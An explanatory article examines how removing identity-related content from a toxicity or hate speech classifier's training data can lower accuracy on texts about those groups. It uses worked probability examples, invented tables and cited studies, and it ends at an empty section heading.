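# Why removing identity-related content from training data can worsen a classifier's accuracy on identity-targeted text

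## What abuse classifiers learn from, and four ways to remove identity content

A toxicity classifier is a machine-learning model that scores how likely readers are to find a text abusive. News sites and social platforms use these scores to hide comments or send them to a human moderator, and researchers use them to measure abuse across millions of posts. A hate speech classifier detects attacks on groups defined by characteristics such as religion, ethnicity, sexuality, gender or disability. Both kinds have long tended to treat the name of such a group as a sign of abuse. Removing texts about these groups from the training data is an obvious remedy, but a model trained without any discussion of Muslims, for example, may be unable to distinguish an attack on Muslims from an ordinary remark about them.

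### From comments to a score

To build an abuse classifier, developers collect real texts and ask people to judge them. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) examined a classifier built from 127,820 comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages, which human raters had labeled toxic or non-toxic. They counted a comment as toxic if it was "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make a reader leave the discussion. The researchers worked at Jigsaw, a unit of Google that also runs Perspective API, a free online service that returns a toxicity score for any short text. Perspective became the field's standard tool, but Jigsaw will switch it off on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

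The labels are only as clear as the instructions given to raters. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the service and finds that Jigsaw's public definition doesn't match its instructions to raters. The definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, while the instructions accept either one. Other projects ask raters for more detail. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), a dataset of toxic language, annotators mark whether a sentence is toxic, which of 24 categories of social group it targets, if any, and which words make it toxic. These group labels help researchers test a classifier on one group at a time, but they also make it easy to remove every text about a group from the data.

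Developers usually start with a language model that has been pretrained, meaning first trained on a large body of unlabelled text. They then fine-tune it by training it further on the labelled comments. *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (2025), which describes a system for rewriting abusive text, gives a typical example. The developers took a small multilingual model with about 135 million parameters and added a final layer that outputs a number p between 0 and 1. They trained it for three passes over labelled examples in 15 languages, holding back a tenth of the data to check progress.

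Training of this kind adjusts the model's parameters to lower the total loss over the labelled texts. For a text that raters labelled abusive, the loss is −log p; for any other text, it is −log(1 − p). An abusive text with a score of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the total, and the same text with a score of 0.1 adds about 2.3. A kind of text that is absent from the labelled set adds nothing, so fine-tuning does not directly correct the model's errors on it.

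Someone has to pick a threshold to turn a score into a decision. Jigsaw told VentureBeat (*How bias creeps into the AI designed to detect toxicity*) that most Perspective users, including the New York Times, set the threshold for flagging comments between 0.7 and 0.9. Researchers often choose 0.7 and, according to Hartmann and colleagues, often don't report the choice.

Some newer systems do not use a labelled training set. A developer writes a prompt that describes hate speech and asks a large language model to classify a text. What the model encodes about a group comes from pretraining and the general training that follows it, so removing texts from a labelled abuse dataset would not affect the model unless it had been trained on that dataset.

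### Counting the errors

A false positive is a harmless text that the classifier flags, and a false negative is an abusive text that it doesn't flag. Suppose a classifier judges 1,000 comments, 100 of which are abusive. That share is close to the 9.6% in the general test set of Dixon and colleagues, but the counts below are invented.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 70 | 30 | 100 |
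| Not abusive | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 115 | 885 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of abusive texts that the classifier flags, here 70 of 100, or 70%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are abusive, 70 of 115, or about 61%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here about 65%, and it is low if either one is low. Accuracy is the share of all texts that the classifier labels correctly, here 92.5%, which is only 2.5 points above what a classifier would reach by flagging nothing.

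Recall, the false positive rate, precision, F1 and accuracy all depend on the threshold. Many experiments therefore report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen abusive text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and guessing would give 0.5.

The same classifier can err in opposite directions on different material. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services on test sets split evenly between hateful and harmless texts. One of them, Perspective, missed 75% of the hateful texts in ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of veiled hate, and flagged only 1% of the harmless ones. On HateXplain, a collection of short and more explicit texts, it missed 21% of the hateful texts and flagged 42% of the harmless ones. A single error rate would hide this difference, and a single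 rate for texts about many groups would likewise hide differences between the groups.

### Why developers take identity content out

The best-known complaint concerns the sentence "I am a gay man". Dixon and colleagues reported that early classifiers trained on the Wikipedia comments gave it an unreasonably high toxicity score because words such as "gay" appeared disproportionately often in comments that raters had labelled toxic. *Google’s Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias* (Roberts, Fortune, 2017) relayed a finding that Perspective scored "I am a gay black woman" at 87% and "I am a man" very low. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) tested a classifier that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. In an example from Jigsaw's own slides, the announcement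 of a gay and lesbian film festival scored 0.82.

Users found the false positives that ordinary testing had missed. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a short teaching text about the episode, the Perspective model did well on its test data, and the team had rechecked the raters' labels for accuracy.

How much of this problem remains depends on the system. The five commercial services in the 2025 audit still relied heavily on identity terms, the words that name a group. Prompted language models do better on plain neutral statements. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), Llama-3 got about 8% of these wrong on HateCheck, a suite of short sentences written to test hate speech classifiers, but it got 94% wrong when a text quoted hate speech in order to object to it. Newer models make fewer errors on such quotations. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different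 Construct*, ran four current models on HateCheck in September 2026, and one that they singled out for its trouble with these quotations got 27 of 173 wrong.

Developers remove data to reduce false positives, but also to keep hateful material out of a model, which matters most for language models that generate text. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open multilingual language model, reports scoring web documents with a toxicity classifier and dropping the 5% with the highest scores in each language. The classifier's training labels covered racial, religious, gender-related and disability-related bias as well as violence, so it was trained largely to detect abuse of groups.

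Another argument for removal is the intuition that a model cannot be biased about something absent from its training data. This is partly right for identity terms. If a developer replaces "gay" and "straight" with the same placeholder, "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" become identical inputs and must get identical scores. Garg and colleagues call this method "blindness". They also point out that a model can still attach a bias to other words that hint at the group, such as "church" and "temple" in a sentence about worship.

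### Four different operations

"Removing identity content" can mean at least four procedures. The table shows what each one does to "I am a gay man" and, for comparison, to an abusive sentence.

| Operation | "I am a gay man" | "I hate all gay people" |
|---|---|---|
| Delete every text that mentions the group | Gone | Gone |
| Delete only the abusive mentions | Stays, with the label "not abusive" | Gone |
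| Remove or mask the identity term | Becomes "I am a man" or "I am a GROUP man" | Becomes "I hate all people" or "I hate all GROUP people" |
| Filter pretraining documents | Stays in the labelled set; leaves the pretraining text if its document scores too high | Same rule, with a high score more likely |

Example deletion removes every text that mentions a group, which leaves the classifier with no labelled examples, abusive or not, about that group. A fine-tuned model may still carry over a good deal from pretraining, where the word "gay" occurs in news reports, novels and encyclopedias. The older network that Dixon and colleagues used had no pretrained language model to supply this background. Using a keyword list to select texts for deletion misses those that refer to a group indirectly, while using raters' group labels can catch some of them.

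If only abusive mentions are deleted, every remaining text about gay people is harmless, so the word "gay" becomes evidence of harmlessness in the training data. A classifier could learn that association as readily as it learned the opposite one from the original comments. It might well stop flagging "I am a gay man" as abusive, but it could also miss more attacks.

Masking keeps the texts and their labels but removes the information about who a sentence concerns. After masking, "I hate all people" is still hostile, so a general toxicity label still fits, but a hate speech label no longer does because the sentence doesn't attack a protected group. A neutral placeholder preserves the fact that some group is the target, though a model still cannot distinguish one group from another. Garg and colleagues found no significant harm to their classifier's performance from masking. That result is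 weak evidence about deletion, because their model still trained on every comment, abusive and neutral, with the rest of its wording intact.

Filtering happens earliest, before anyone fine-tunes a classifier, and it usually removes whole documents based on another classifier's scores. If that classifier overrates the toxicity of harmless text about gay people, as Perspective did, the filter removes neutral mentions from the pretraining text along with the abuse. The labelled comments used for fine-tuning may still be complete, and the developer may not know what the filter removed.

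### The claim and what would refute it

Bikkanur and Zorian (2019), in *Debiasing Personal Identities in Toxicity Classification*, compared a classifier trained on comments that largely avoid identity groups with one trained on a mixture. They concluded that identity-related content in the training set is "actually necessary to make accurate classifications". A small experiment with one dataset and one pretrained model cannot establish that much. A narrower claim is easier to defend. A classifier trained on data after one of the four operations can be worse at separating abusive mentions of a group from neutral ones than a classifier of the same design trained on the original data, even when the two perform about equally well on the full test set.

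The second half of the claim is plausible because texts about any one group are often a small part of a test set, so a classifier can fail on one group and still score well overall. All four models that Wang and Song tested scored above 0.95 in balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless texts that a classifier correctly lets through. But two of the four missed hateful statements about women more often than identical statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. Wang and Song did not alter any training data, so their study cannot show that removal causes such gaps, but it does show that a good overall score after a removal would not rule them out.

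The most direct evidence against the claim would be a classifier trained after removal that matches one trained on the original data in both recall and false positive rate on texts about the group. One such result would be weak evidence, but similar results across groups and datasets would make the claim hard to maintain for that removal method. An equal drop in performance on texts that mention no group would also count against the claim, because the classifier would then have become worse overall.

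Deleting examples shrinks the training set and usually changes its base rate, the share of texts that are abusive, which complicates the comparison. If the loss in accuracy disappears when both training sets have the same size and base rate, the missing group was not the cause. The developer would still have a worse classifier, but could repair it without restoring any of the deleted texts.

If removal makes a classifier miss more abuse of gay people but flag fewer harmless sentences about them, its scores for such texts may only have shifted downward. A lower threshold for those texts could then recover the missed abuse. The AUC on texts about gay people can help identify this case, because a uniform shift leaves it unchanged. If the AUC holds steady while recall falls, the classifier can still rank abusive mentions above neutral ones, and the problem is the threshold. A fall in both means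 the classifier has become worse at telling them apart.

Pretraining could also make the claim false in some cases. A large model fine-tuned with no labelled mentions of a group might do as well on that group as one fine-tuned with thousands. Example deletion would then be harmless for that model and group. The result would not extend to a model if a filter had removed mentions of the group from its pretraining text.

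## How skewed labels turn a group's name into a sign of abuse

High toxicity scores for sentences such as "I am a gay man" stem from how often identity terms appear in toxic training comments. Dixon and colleagues compared the frequency of 51 identity terms in toxic Wikipedia comments with their frequency in all comments. "Gay" appears in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. "Atheist" is about equally common in both, and "heterosexual" is slightly rarer in toxic comments.

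### From word counts to a probability

A classifier needs the reverse figure. Given a comment that contains "gay", how likely is it to be toxic? Bayes' rule gives the answer if the base rate is known. In the test set, which Dixon and colleagues sampled from the same collection of comments, it was 9.6%, so:

P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

Of 100,000 such comments, 9,600 would be toxic, and 288 of those (3%) would contain "gay". The word would appear in 500 comments in total, so about 58% of the comments containing it would be toxic.

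Adding logarithms gives the same result and is closer to what a classifier computes. Before considering the words in a comment, we can calculate the odds that it is toxic by dividing the probability that it is toxic by the probability that it isn't. This gives 0.096 / 0.904, or about 0.106, which has a natural logarithm of −2.24. The likelihood ratio measures how much the word "gay" should change this estimate. It is the share of toxic comments that contain the word (3%) divided by the share of non-toxic comments that contain it (212 of 90,400, or 0.23%), which is about 13. Its logarithm is 2.55. Adding the two logarithms gives log-odds of 0.31, or a probability of 58%.

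Logistic regression, one of the simplest text classifiers, works this way. It starts from a constant and adds a weight for each word in the text. If words occurred independently of one another within each class, the right weight for "gay" would be 2.55.

| Term | In toxic comments | In all comments | Implied share toxic | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% | 13 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% | 8.7 |
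| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% | 5.9 |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% | 2.2 |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% | 0.9 |

The first two columns of figures are the published counts, and the other two follow from them and the base rate. The published figures are rounded, apparently to one significant digit. If so, the true share for "gay" could be anywhere from about 44% to 75%, and the share for "muslim" anywhere from roughly the base rate to 25%. Rounding can't explain the skew for "gay", but it might explain the skew for "muslim".

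A score of 0.58 would fall below the thresholds of 0.7 to 0.9 that most Perspective users set, so this count alone can't explain the worst false positives. Length probably contributes, since Dixon and colleagues found that toxic comments tend to be shorter, and "I am a gay man" is very short. They also attribute the false positives partly to overfitting, meaning that the model learned chance patterns in its training set.

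### Why the model neglects the context

A better classifier would learn that "gay" is harmless in some contexts and part of an insult in others. The networks that Dixon and colleagues trained can learn such patterns, but doing so would have reduced the training loss only slightly.

During training, every toxic comment that contains "gay" raises the word's weight by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the comment's current score. Every non-toxic comment that contains it lowers the weight in proportion to p. In logistic regression without further constraints, these effects cancel out when the average score of the training comments containing "gay" equals the share of them that are toxic, about 58%. A classifier can reach that average by scoring all of these comments 0.58, or by scoring the toxic ones near 1 and the others near 0, which requires using the context.

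Using the context lowers the loss only slightly. About 640 of the 127,820 training comments would contain "gay", about 370 of them toxic. If the classifier gave all 640 a score of 0.58, their average loss would be about 0.68. Spread over the whole training set, that is 0.0034 per comment, which is the most that a perfect reading of the context could save. A classifier that ignored every word and gave each comment the base rate would have an average loss of 0.32, about a hundred times as much, so learning to recognise common insults lowers the loss far more.

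The 270 neutral comments probably also cover many different topics, so each harmless context appears only a few times. Dixon and colleagues write that with too little data the model has "no error signal" that would force it to distinguish harmless uses from abusive ones, so they added neutral mentions.

Conversation AI, a collaborative research effort on machine learning for online discussion, describes the extreme case in which every comment that mentions sexuality is a personal attack. A model trained on those comments will probably learn that any discussion of sexuality is toxic, even if the raters judged every comment correctly. In the arithmetic above, the number of neutral mentions falls to zero and the likelihood ratio becomes infinite, so no example in the data lowers the term's weight.

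In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) looked for this reliance in BERT, a pretrained language model that they fine-tuned on posts from the social network Gab. They measured a word's influence by masking it, recording how much the hate score changed, and averaging that change over many contexts generated by a language model. "Jews", "muslim" and "mosques" ranked among the twenty most influential words, along with many slurs, even though averaging should give a modest value to a word that matters only in certain contexts.

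### Finding the skewed words

Researchers can look for such words before training anything. A common measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(word, toxic) = log₂ [ P(word and toxic) / (P(word) × P(toxic)) ]

A PMI of zero means the word carries no information about the label. "Gay" occurs in toxic comments six times as often as chance would predict, which gives a PMI of 2.6. The PMI for "muslim" is 1, and for "atheist" it is slightly below zero. PMI can be misleading for rare words, because a word that occurs only once, in a toxic comment, gets the highest value the base rate allows, here about 3.4.

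Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, ranked the words in two Twitter datasets by how strongly they were associated with abuse, measured by pointwise mutual information. In a dataset close to a random sample, the top ten were all insults, slurs or swear words. In the other, which Waseem and Hovy had built from keyword searches, the top four were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer". Many of its tweets were about women commentating on football, and many of those were sexist. Wiegand and colleagues then trained a classifier on this dataset and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, although at most 5% were. Any word can become a false sign of abuse in this way, including words unrelated to any group.

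### Where the skew comes from

Abuse is rare, so a random sample contains few examples to learn from. In *Ex Machina*, which Dixon and colleagues cite for their Wikipedia data, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) had raters label 37,611 randomly chosen comments and found personal attacks in 0.9% of them. They therefore added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking five from around the time of each block. Attacks made up 16.9% of the added comments and 11.7% of the combined set.

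Adding abuse like this raises the starting odds of toxicity for every word. It need not change the likelihood ratio if the added attacks use "gay" about as often as other attacks do. With a ratio of 13 and a base rate of 0.9%, only about 10% of comments containing "gay" would be toxic. Much of the 58% would then come from the sampling, though a comment containing the word would still be about eleven times as likely to be toxic as the average comment.

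Keyword searches can do more damage, because they also change the likelihood ratio. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022), an analysis of three datasets of offensive language, distinguishes boosted random sampling, which applies criteria to a random sample to increase the share of abuse, from biased sampling, which applies the criteria from the start. In a biased sample, whoever chooses the search words largely decides which topics appear with abuse. Wiegand and colleagues found an extreme case in a dataset by Warner and Hirschberg, where almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" are in abusive posts, although only 14.3% of all posts are abusive. That implies a likelihood ratio of up to about 24, nearly twice the one for "gay" on Wikipedia.

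A few prolific users can add to the problem. A single account wrote 99% of the tweets labelled racist in the Waseem and Hovy dataset, so a classifier trained on it may be learning that user's favourite subjects.

Other researchers collect posts from sites where hate is common. Kennedy and colleagues used Gab, which has many far-right users, and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. Their Gab posts were a random sample of the network, so a link between "muslim" and hate is probably real on Gab, but it doesn't hold everywhere. They also ran their Gab classifier on 12,500 New York Times articles that contained group names. They assumed these articles were free of hate speech, but the classifier flagged about 22%.

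Some groups also attract more abuse than ordinary discussion on mainstream sites. People use "gay" and "queer" as general insults too, which may partly explain why their ratios are so much higher than the one for "atheist". Google attributes Perspective's false positives to real skew. It says an audit found that raters had correctly labelled most training comments with terms for race, religion or gender as toxic. It adds that most online comments with these terms were toxic.

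That last step is doubtful, because a training set with extra abuse in it can't show how often people use a word abusively online. Google gives no counts, and of the 13 terms for which Dixon and colleagues published figures, only "gay" is above one half. Perspective's training data may have differed from the published Wikipedia set, but supporting the general statement would take a random sample of online comments.

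To find out whether sampling created the skew or it exists on the platform, a developer can label a random sample of the platform's texts about the group. A toxic share near the platform's base rate means that sampling created the skew, while a share well above it means that the skew is real on that platform. The classifier can't distinguish the two because both produce the same training examples. Even a real skew is a poor reason to flag "I am a gay man", since the wording shows that it is harmless.

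### Whether the pattern persists

Later classifiers still scored texts differently depending on the group named. In *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024) filled 333 sentence templates from HateCheck with the names of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. They left out templates containing slurs specific to one group, so the seven versions of each template differed only in a neutral group name. From the score of each of the 2,331 sentences, they subtracted the median score for its template, then averaged the differences by group.

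The study tested five classifiers. HateBERT is a version of BERT trained further on posts from banned Reddit communities. ToxDect-roberta is a toxicity classifier whose developers had tried to reduce this kind of bias. The others were Perspective's score for attacks on identity and two sizes of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier built on Meta's Llama models. All five gave higher scores to sentences about gay people, Black people and Muslims, and lower scores to sentences about women and disabled people. ToxDect-roberta had the largest shift, scoring sentences about Black people 33.9 points higher out of 100. The larger Llama Guard was less biased than the smaller one.

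To measure how the shifts affected accuracy, Jin and colleagues used more natural sentences written by GPT-3.5, 606 to 741 per group. The table gives precision and recall for hateful texts.

| Classifier | Black people | Women | Disabled people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxDect-roberta | 70% / 96% | 71% / 25% | 82% / 23% |
| Perspective | 84% / 97% | 98% / 62% | 98% / 55% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 88% / 98% | 100% / 83% | 99% / 93% |

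ToxDect-roberta caught nearly all the hate against Black people, but 30% of the texts it flagged about them were harmless. It missed three quarters of the hate against women. Perspective's errors seem to come partly from scoring all texts about a group too high or too low by a similar amount. When Jin and colleagues subtracted each group's average shift, Perspective's recall for women rose from 62% to 78%, while its precision fell from 98% to 95%. The same correction hardly changed the results for ToxDect-roberta or Llama Guard, whose scores cluster near 0 and 1.

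The low scores for women may come from the opposite skew, with the word "women" appearing mostly in harmless training texts. Jin and colleagues could not check this because they tested finished classifiers, and the tweet dataset behind ToxDect-roberta has no published counts by group. Emotional tone was also a misleading signal. HateBERT was right on only 32% of harmless texts that expressed negative emotions, such as sadness about hate speech, compared with 91% of harmless texts that expressed positive emotions.

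Hartmann and colleagues found a similar pattern in the commercial services they audited. They compared sentences that differed only in whether they named a minority or the corresponding majority, and "gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average. They suspect that most sentences containing the word in the training data are labeled hateful. The providers' data are not public, but in HateXplain, 85% of the sentences that contained one of the audit's neutral minority terms were labeled as hate.

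A high false positive rate on texts about groups is not enough to establish this bias. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six general-purpose language models on harmless ToxiGen statements about groups. The share they flagged ranged from 1% for OLMo-2-7B to 94% for Llama-3.1-8B. But that Llama model seems to flag almost everything, since it also flagged 85% of harmless texts across all seven of Hu's benchmarks, many of which have nothing to do with identity.

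In the most recent test, naming a group largely stopped making models more likely to flag a sentence as abuse. Wang and Song put the same seven groups into 421 HateCheck templates, 96 of them harmless, and found that the four current models flagged harmless sentences at nearly the same rate whichever group they named. The differences that remained in the full suite came from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. The exception was hate against women, which models missed more often than hate against other groups. In 22 of the 30 templates where one model missed it, the model's written rationale described the sentence as personal dislike or as aimed at an individual, but cited protected status when an identical sentence named another group. Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt did not close the gap, even though the definition lists sex as a protected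 characteristic.

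## What a classifier learns when every mention of a group is deleted

Deleting every comment that mentions a group also deletes the skewed counts. "Gay" had a likelihood ratio of about 13 in the Wikipedia comments, but if no training comment contains the word, the ratio becomes zero divided by zero. The classifier then has no evidence about whether "gay" signals abuse or is harmless, and no evidence that some remarks are abusive only because they are about gay people.

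### The weights that deletion leaves undetermined

A small logistic regression makes the loss precise. Let M be 1 if a comment mentions the group and 0 if it doesn't. Let H be 1 if the comment contains hostile words, such as insults or threats, and 0 otherwise. The model calculates the log-odds that the comment is abusive:

log-odds = a + b × M + c × H + d × M × H

The constant a is the log-odds for a comment with neither feature. The weight b is how much a mention changes the log-odds when there are no hostile words, and c is how much hostile words change them when there is no mention. The interaction weight d corrects the sum when both occur. For instance, people who write about a group often quote insults against it, so hostile words may be weaker evidence of abuse in those comments than elsewhere, which would make d negative. Kennedy and colleagues argue that models should match group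 names with the right context rather than ignore them, and this model does so through d.

Let p again be a comment's score, and let y be its label, 1 for abuse and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts b in proportion to the sum of (p − y) × M over all training comments, and d in proportion to the sum of (p − y) × M × H. After example deletion, M is 0 in every remaining comment, so both sums are zero. The "error signal" that Dixon and colleagues described as missing is therefore zero for b and d, however badly the model would score texts about the group, and any values of b and d fit the training data equally well.

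Training leaves b and d at their starting values, whether zero or small random numbers, unless the developer adds a penalty on large weights, which pulls them towards zero. With both at zero, the model scores a comment about the group just as it would any other comment with the same value of H. This helps it score "I am a gay man" correctly, because that comment contains no hostile words.

### A worked example

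Take an invented set of 20,000 comments, of which 1,000 mention a particular group. Those 1,000 break down as follows.

| | Hostile words | No hostile words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Not abusive | 140 | 560 | 700 |
| Total | 320 | 680 | 1,000 |

The 120 abusive comments without hostile words rely on a stereotype alone. The 140 harmless comments with hostile words quote or report abuse, often to object to it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) give a real pair that shows both difficulties in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*. "Jews are born greedy" contains no slur or threat, and a reply that traces the charge to medieval stereotypes repeats the same words to reject them. A reader needs to know the stereotype to see what is wrong with the original. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review of the field,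 gives this need for context or real-world knowledge as the reason implicit hate is hard to identify.

Suppose that among the other 19,000 comments, 90% of those with hostile words and 1% of those without are abusive. The model learns a = −4.6 and c = 6.8 from these comments. After deletion, it applies the same rates to comments about the group, where the true rates are 56% (180 of 320) with hostile words and 18% (120 of 680) without. To match the true rates, the model would need b = 3.1 and d = −5.0, which it could learn only from the deleted comments.

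At a threshold of 0.5, these wrong scores don't change the model's decisions. Whether or not it is trained on the deleted comments, the model flags the 320 mentions that contain hostile words and lets the other 680 through. It has in effect learned that hostile words mean abuse, and it classifies 740 of the 1,000 mentions correctly.

To do better, a classifier needs finer features, such as phrases that introduce a quotation or express a stereotype. "Born greedy" is a mild joke when said of a dog but an old slander when said of Jews, so the classifier again needs a weight for the interaction between the phrase and the group. Deleting every mention of the group leaves all such interactions undetermined. A classifier trained on both abusive and neutral mentions may learn them. Suppose it catches 255 of the 300 abusive mentions and wrongly flags 56 of the 700 harmless ones.

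| Classifier | Recall | False positive rate | Mentions labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags every mention | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| Flags nothing | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Flags hostile words (mentions deleted) | 60% | 20% | 74% |
| Trained on mixed mentions | 85% | 8% | 89.9% |

A badly skewed training set could produce a classifier that flags every mention of the group. Deleting the mentions from that set raises accuracy on the group from 30% to 74%, which is only 4 points better than flagging nothing and nearly 16 points worse than the classifier trained on mixed mentions. The classifier trained after deletion misses 120 attacks and flags 140 harmless comments, compared with 45 and 56 for the mixed classifier. A developer who compares results only before and after deletion will see the improvement but not the gap with the mixed classifier. Moving the threshold won't close that gap, because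 the model trained after deletion gives mentions only two different scores.

The 89.9% is an assumption. The possible gain depends on how often abusive texts lack hostile words and how often harmless texts contain them, which the example sets at 40% and 20%. The counts in *Hidden behind the obvious* give a rough check, though they cover posts on all topics and include only slurs and profanity as hostile words. In the AbuseEval dataset, 74% of abusive posts contain no such word, and 6% of harmless posts contain one. In the much larger Founta dataset, the figures are 46% and 8%. In the Davidson dataset, 98% of abusive posts and 96% of harmless ones contain such words, because its creators searched for slurs to find posts.

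The same study fine-tuned BERT on each of the three datasets. Each time, BERT tended to label posts without slurs or profanity as harmless, even when they were abusive. Nobody had deleted mentions of any group from the data, so having the examples does not guarantee that a model will use them well.

Classifiers seem to learn to distinguish quoted abuse from direct abuse more easily if the training data contain both. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) tested simple word-based classifiers on misogyny in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. One test paired abusive sentences with sentences condemning abuse that contained the same slurs. The researchers masked the slurs, leaving only cues such as "don't say" or "wrong". The best classifier labelled both sentences correctly in 82% of pairs. It flagged none of the 72 condemnations and missed 14 of the 72 abusive sentences. Ordinary posts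 would probably be harder to classify than these controlled examples.

### What changes in a neural network

A neural network represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. Later layers combine the embeddings into a score, so no single weight stands for "mentions the group". If a word never occurs in the fine-tuning data, the classifier's errors are never used to adjust that word's embedding. *Mapping Unseen Words to Task-Trained Embedding Spaces* (2015) points out that training also changes the embeddings of the other words, so the unseen word's old embedding may no longer be comparable with theirs.

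Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, proved a version of this for a simple network. The network multiplies an input x by a matrix B to get features, then multiplies the features by a vector v, the "head", to get a prediction. The gradient for B is a sum over the training examples, and each term contains that example's input x. If a direction u is at right angles to every training input, each term gives zero when multiplied by u, so the features Bu stay exactly as pretraining left them. Meanwhile v and the rest of B adapt to each other, and the new head may fit the old features badly.

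Kumar and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only the head and leaves the pretrained features unchanged. Across ten image datasets, full fine-tuning had higher average accuracy than linear probing on images like the training images (85% against 83%), but lower average accuracy on images from a different source or in a different style (59% against 66%).

The proof covers linear regression, and the experiments involve no text. A comment about a group missing from the training data still shares most of its words with the training comments, so only a small part of it lies in an unseen direction. The result gives reason to suspect that fine-tuning on data that never mentions a group could damage what the model learned about that group in pretraining, but it doesn't measure the damage in abuse classifiers.

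A possible remedy is to train the head first and then the whole network. This method beat both others on average in the same experiments. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) casts some doubt on the explanation for why this works. In that study's small network, the method distorted the pretrained features about as much as ordinary fine-tuning did.

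For abuse detection, the closest evidence on the interaction comes from *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, by Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B, a 9-billion-parameter language model, to mark threats in a dataset called PLEAD. Its F1 was 73.8 on PLEAD's own test posts, but 56.6 on synthetic posts that recombined phrases from PLEAD so that each threat occurred equally often with every target. Gemma had seen all of these phrases in training, but not all of the combinations. In terms of the small model, the data had determined b and c but not d.

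Most of the errors were missed threats. The model detected "should be shot" in a post attacking lesbians but missed it in one about Indigenous Australians. That comparison is imperfect because the second post also reports what "some people believe". The overall scores are better evidence. Calabrese and colleagues largely solved the problem by training the same model on a similar number of recombined posts, which raised its F1 on such posts to 76.1, while its F1 on the original test set was still 73.0.

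The benefit was much smaller for groups and phrases that the recombined posts did not cover. On a benchmark built from such groups and phrases, replacing three quarters of the original training data with recombined posts raised F1 for full hate speech classification from about 47 to about 50. A reviewer judged only 76% of a sample of the benchmark's labels correct, but the models scored far below that level.

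### Deleting only the abusive or only the neutral mentions

Partial deletion gives the classifier a misleading error signal about the group. In the invented example, if a developer deletes the 300 abusive mentions and keeps the 700 neutral ones, every remaining mention is harmless, including the 140 with hostile words. Each one lowers the weight b whenever the model gives it a score above zero, and no example raises b. The weight keeps falling until training stops or a penalty on large weights halts it. The name then counts as evidence that a text is harmless, and the classifier lets all 1,000 mentions through, getting 70% of them right but catching no abuse.

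If the developer keeps the 300 abusive mentions and deletes the neutral ones, b rises in the same way and the name becomes a sign of abuse. The classifier then flags all 1,000 mentions and is correct on 30% of them. This is an extreme form of the bias that Jin and colleagues measured in finished detectors.

Partial deletion has the same effect to a smaller degree. If a developer keeps a random fraction r of the abusive mentions and a random fraction s of the neutral ones, the log-odds for every mention shift by ln(r/s). The weight b changes by this amount, and d stays the same. The table shows how the scores in the example change when the developer deletes nine tenths of one kind of mention.

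| Mentions kept | Score with hostile words | Score without |
|---|---|---|
| All | 56% | 18% |
| A tenth of the abusive, all of the neutral | 11% | 2% |
| All of the abusive, a tenth of the neutral | 93% | 68% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags no mentions in the second row and all of them in the third. Partial deletion can be enough to produce the worst decisions.

A developer can repair this kind of damage more easily than the damage from deleting every mention. The scores still rank comments with hostile words above the others, so anyone who knows r and s can subtract ln(r/s) from the log-odds of every mention. If the developer deleted nine tenths of the abusive mentions, this means adding back 2.3. The correction is impossible if r or s is zero, and it assumes that the developer deleted at random. Removing the most explicit attacks, for example, also changes d.

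Data can also be one-sided without any deletion. In the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues used, "bisexual" appears in 0.03% of all comments and 0.01% of toxic ones. In the training set, that is about 38 comments, of which about one is toxic. A network might still score "bisexual" much like "gay" because the two words occur in similar contexts, so the counts alone don't show what the classifier learned.

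### When the argument weakens

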